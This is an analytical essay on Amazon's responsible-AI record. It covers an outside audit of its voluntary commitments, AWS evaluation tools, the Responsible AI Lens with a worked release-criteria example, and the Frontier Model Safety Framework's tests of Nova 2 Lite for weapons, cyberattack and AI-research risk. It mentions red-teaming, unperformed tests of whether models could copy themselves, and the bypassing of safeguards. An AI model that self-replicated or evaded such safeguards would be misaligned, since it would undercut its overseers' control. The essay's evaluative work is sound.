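Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents that the 16 eventual signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. A zero means they didn't find sufficient public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero on it.

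Amazon met 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7%, the same as Meta. The average was 53.3%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. Commitments with more indicators count for more in that total. If all eight commitments count equally, Amazon's score falls to 61%.

Amazon scored 33% on red-teaming. It received the point for internal tests but not the points for external tests or for covering all the risks in the commitment. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had tested whether its models could copy themselves, or what might happen when the models used tools and interacted with other systems. Amazon scored 86% on public reporting, missing only the point for the results of adversarial testing, because it had described its red-teaming methods but had not published what the testers found.

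Some of the scores are debatable. Amazon received a point for audio watermarking because its Nova models did not produce audio. It lost the point for external red-teaming because the researchers found "no relevant evidence", although elsewhere they note that Amazon reported using it. Reversing both scores would leave the total unchanged. Amazon later named outside firms that had evaluated Nova Premier, which would have strengthened its case. But at the end of 2024, a bank considering Nova could find out that testers had attacked the models, but not how often the attacks succeeded.

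## From principles to release decisions: the work of 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2024, AWS was promoting responsible AI as good for business as well as a way to prevent harm. In the survey AWS ran with Accenture and cited in its December post, nearly half the companies called responsible AI pivotal to growing their AI-related revenue.

The survey shows what companies believe, which may differ from what happened to their revenue. Companies that do well out of AI can also better afford a responsible AI programme. Both sponsors also sell help with AI. The argument is plausible where customers notice the harm, since people stop using a chatbot that misleads them. It is much weaker where customers don't notice, since a lender, for example, loses little revenue if its model wrongly rejects applicants who never learn why.

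The post also announced tools, including two for evaluation that were the most relevant to Hallinan's view that customers must test for themselves. The first lets a customer use one language model to judge another's answers on criteria such as correctness, completeness and harmfulness. Bedrock's older automatic scoring relied on methods such as exact text matching, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. AWS says the judge comes close to human quality at much lower cost. AWS also publishes the judge's full prompts and scoring rubrics, so customers can see how it scores answers. The judge can still be wrong, so a careful customer would grade a sample by hand to see how often its scores match human ones.

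The second tool tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the question. It scores the retrieval and the answer separately. This is useful because a wrong answer may come from fetching the wrong document or from misreporting the right one, and the two errors need different fixes.

AWS made larger claims for Guardrails, saying it blocked "up to 85% more harmful content" than the models' own protections and filtered over 75% of invented answers in applications that retrieve or summarise documents. The first figure is a best case, so buyers can infer little from it about typical performance. The second implies that up to a quarter of invented answers still got through.

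### What the ISO certificate covers

AWS also used the post to publicise its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems throughout their life. In November 2024 it had become the first major cloud provider to announce this certification, which covered its Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe services. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that a follow-up audit in November 2025 produced no findings.

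The standard applies to a management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. An auditor can confirm that a company assesses risks and assigns someone to deal with them, but two companies could both pass and sell models with very different error rates. iBeta's test of face matching provides a different kind of evidence from the certificate because it measured how often the software was right.

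The certificate still has some value, because an outsider has checked that AWS has a procedure for handling complaints, and a company without one will probably repeat its mistakes. But the audit covered AWS, not anything its customers had built, so Patil goes too far in suggesting that it should reassure customers about their own ability to build AI applications responsibly. The original four services also did not include Rekognition, the service with the most contentious history.

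### The Responsible AI Lens

The Responsible AI Lens covers the customers' side of the work. AWS (2025) released it on 18 November 2025 with updates to two older lenses on machine learning and generative AI. A lens is a specialised supplement to the Well-Architected Framework, AWS's guide to building on its cloud. Teams can import it into an AWS tool and work through its questions. Hallinan and Chadha signed the launch post but credited the Lens to scientists and solution architects from across the company, so it is unclear how much of it is Hallinan's.

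Its three design principles are similar to what he and Kearns had argued before. "Responsible by design" means considering the dimensions of responsible AI from the start, when problems are easier to fix. "Scope use cases narrowly" repeats the advice from 2023. "Follow the science" means using evidence to decide whether to release a system.

AWS's *Architecting for AI excellence* (2025) adds that people often use applications in ways the developers did not anticipate, so a narrow scope records only the uses a team designed and tested for.

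The Lens uses the example of the application that writes descriptions of flats for sale. Besides the risk of leaking private details, AWS considers whether the text is equally welcoming to every group of buyers, whether the flats have the features described, and whether the pictures are safe, accurate and watermarked. AWS does not take the example further. The list below gives the Lens's eight focus areas in order, each with an illustration of what an estate agency building this application might do.

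1. Describe the use case. The agency wants draft listings that its agents will check before publication. It considers whether a simple template would do instead, and identifies everyone affected, including past occupants.
2. Assess benefits and risks. Agents save time and buyers get fuller descriptions, but a buyer might travel across town to see a balcony that does not exist.
3. Define release criteria. No more than 2% of draft listings may contain a false statement about the property.
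4. Design datasets. The agency gathers test properties that resemble its real ones, including old buildings with poor records.
5. Design the AI system. The software removes owners' names before the model sees the records, and requires a source for every feature the model mentions.
6. Make an evidence-based release decision. The agency compares the test results with its criteria and considers the risks that remain.
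7. Provide downstream guidance and transparency. It tells agents which statements to check and tells buyers that AI drafted the text.
8. Manage post-release monitoring and decommissioning. It tracks complaints and corrections, and decides in advance what would make it withdraw the system.

AWS recommends reading through all eight first and then tackling them in whatever order suits the project.

### Turning a risk into a release criterion

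The balcony is a risk, but the agency cannot test for it until it has decided what to count. It has to separate facts such as "south-facing" from opinions such as "charming", and treat an invented parking space as more serious than a room measurement that is out by a centimetre. It also has to decide whether to set its limit per statement or per listing. Suppose a listing contains 20 factual statements, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being false. The chance of at least one false statement is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The system would only just meet a limit of 2% per listing, but a limit of 2% per statement would be roughly 20 times looser than its actual error rate.

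It is harder to write a criterion for whether a listing is equally welcoming, because there is no property record to compare it with. The agency could generate listings for the same flat with different details about the neighbourhood and ask people from several groups to rate them. It would still have to decide how large a difference in the ratings to accept, the same problem Kearns described in 2023.

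Release criteria can also conflict. Removing everything that might identify an owner protects privacy, but it may also remove a renovation date that buyers would want to know. A strict check for false statements may leave descriptions so bare that agents rewrite them by hand, which removes the application's benefit. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, part of the Lens, advises teams to map such conflicts, reconsider their thresholds, and record their final choices with reasons. A team might, for example, put privacy first and accept somewhat lower accuracy.

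The written record matters because the team can change its own thresholds. AWS lets teams take the focus areas in any order, so a team could raise its limit from 2% to 4% after seeing a result of 3%. That would defeat the purpose of the limit, but an honest record would show that the team raised it after seeing the result.

An unmet criterion does not automatically stop a release either. AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* tells teams to choose a strategy for each one, document the limitations and uncertainties they cannot fully address, and hold a review where stakeholders consider whether the business objectives still support release, given the remaining risks. The agency might keep the application but require an agent to check every feature against the property record. It might also release the application unchanged if the stakeholders at the review agree, though past occupants are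 unlikely to be present.

### Five failures in 500 tests

Even deciding whether a system has met a criterion is harder than it looks. In this hypothetical example, the agency tests 500 listings against its 2% limit and finds false statements in 5 of them, a rate of 1%. Most teams would be happy to release the system with that result.

But another 500 listings would probably give a slightly different number. A confidence interval shows the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval is a standard choice when failures are rare:

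(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.01), n is the number of tests (500), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, so the test does not establish that the application meets the 2% limit. If the agency publishes 20,000 listings a year, about 90 to 460 of them could plausibly contain false statements, and the limit allows 400.

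The agency could either run more tests or improve the system. If it found 10 failures in 1,000 tests, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval's upper end would fall to about 1.8%. With only 500 tests, the improved system would need to have three failures or fewer to bring the upper end below 2%.

All this assumes that the tests are a random sample of the listings the application will write. It also matters which listings fail. If four of the five failures came from the 50 old buildings in the sample, the observed failure rate for old buildings would be 8%, with an interval from about 3% to 19%. The agency should confirm such a pattern on new data, because it would have noticed the pattern only after looking at the results. Releasing the application for old buildings in the meantime would be unwise.

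The Lens gives limited help here. In its guidance on trade-offs, AWS asks teams to document their thresholds and reasons, but does not mention sample sizes or confidence intervals. The instruction to document uncertainties is in the guidance on unmet criteria, so a team that sees 1%, compares it with 2% and marks the criterion as met would have no reason to consult it. AWS does warn that teams will have to do "additional digging" to find the best metrics for their criteria. A sentence on sampling error would be easy to add and would fit one of the three principles, to follow the science.

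### Optional by design

AWS is candid about the limits of the Lens. It is for applications that solve a specific problem, not for designing foundation models or for problems that a team could solve without machine learning. It omits practices that AWS considers immature, which matters most in areas where methods are changing quickly, such as security and post-release monitoring. Readers should treat its contents as "considerations, not recommendations or requirements", and not as a compliance checklist. The name "best practices" is odd given this caveat, but the caveat is clear enough.

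This flexibility makes sense because a team that summarises its own meeting notes does not need the same tests as a lender, and AWS cannot know in advance which questions matter to either. Compulsory checklists also tend to teach people to fill in checklists rather than to assess risk.

The drawback is that the team building the system decides which questions are relevant, and a team close to a deadline may decide that few are. AWS marks each best practice as high or medium risk, and it marks the one on trade-offs as high. But the rating refers to the risk that ignoring the practice poses to the reader's own project or business. This repeats the business case of December 2024 and has the same weakness, because a leak of a past occupant's details may do serious harm to that person but only minor harm to the agency.

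Any enforcement has to come from elsewhere. AWS intends the Lens partly for specialists who set their organisations' policies, and a company could make parts of it compulsory for its own teams. A large customer could also require the completed documents from a supplier. Without such a requirement, outsiders learn very little from a company's statement that it "used the Lens", and would learn much more from its thresholds, sample sizes and test results.

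### Who handles severe risks

The Lens is for applications, and the launch post specifically excludes frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. For its own frontier models, Amazon has a separate Frontier Model Safety Framework, published as part of the 2025 AI summit in Paris. The framework covers three dangers, each with a threshold:

- Weapons: the model gives a non-expert enough help, beyond what public tools and research offer, to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
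- Cyberattacks: the model gives a moderately skilled person enough help to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- Automated AI research: the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

Amazon first tests a model's maximum capabilities. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards, tests them, and promises not to deploy the model unless they are adequate. The evaluation team reports the results to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then makes the final decision. This policy is stricter than the Lens, which lets a team release a system with an unmet criterion after a review, but Amazon still decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

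*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 frameworks using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, equal to the median. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%.

Amazon did best on containment, the security measures that prevent someone from stealing a model. Its score of 74% was the highest of the 12, thanks to nearly three pages of detail on measures such as encryption. It scored only 11% for identifying risks. Stelling and colleagues rated companies' documents, not their practices, so a company with good practices and a vague document would score badly. They also found that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success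 rate for attempts to bypass them.

The lack of precise thresholds affected how Amazon judged Nova 2 Lite. In January 2026, eight weeks after its release, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the model was below all three thresholds. They work on Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team, and Hallinan is not a co-author.

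Some of the individual results are more worrying than the overall conclusion. The model scored 29% on a test of virology troubleshooting on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%. Such scores don't show whether the model would help someone carry out an attack, so Amazon also commissioned an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, to run a study with nearly 800 participants. The study put the model below the overall weapons threshold but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in planning radiological attacks. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring.

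Krishna and colleagues do not give the size of this uplift or report repeating the study with the new safeguards. Amazon's threshold is "material" uplift that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Help with planning may fall well short of that, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. AWS does not report the problem in the model's service card, perhaps because the card describes the model with the extra safeguards in place, but a customer who read only the card would not learn of the study's finding.

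On cyberattacks, the model solved six of 40 security challenges (15%) when it had guidance, compared with three (7.5%) for each of two earlier Nova models. Krishna and colleagues call this a 7.5% uplift, although the success rate doubled. The caution about small samples applies here too.

Nova 2 Lite was a long way from automating AI research. When asked to repair a damaged language model, it tried to copy in parts from a smaller one and failed because the parts were the wrong size. In another task it designed a model but overlooked the need to train it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had commented on a draft of the framework, agreed that Nova 2 Lite did not cross the research threshold. Krishna and colleagues write more broadly that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release". METR's published statement covers only the research threshold, and METR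 based it mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied.
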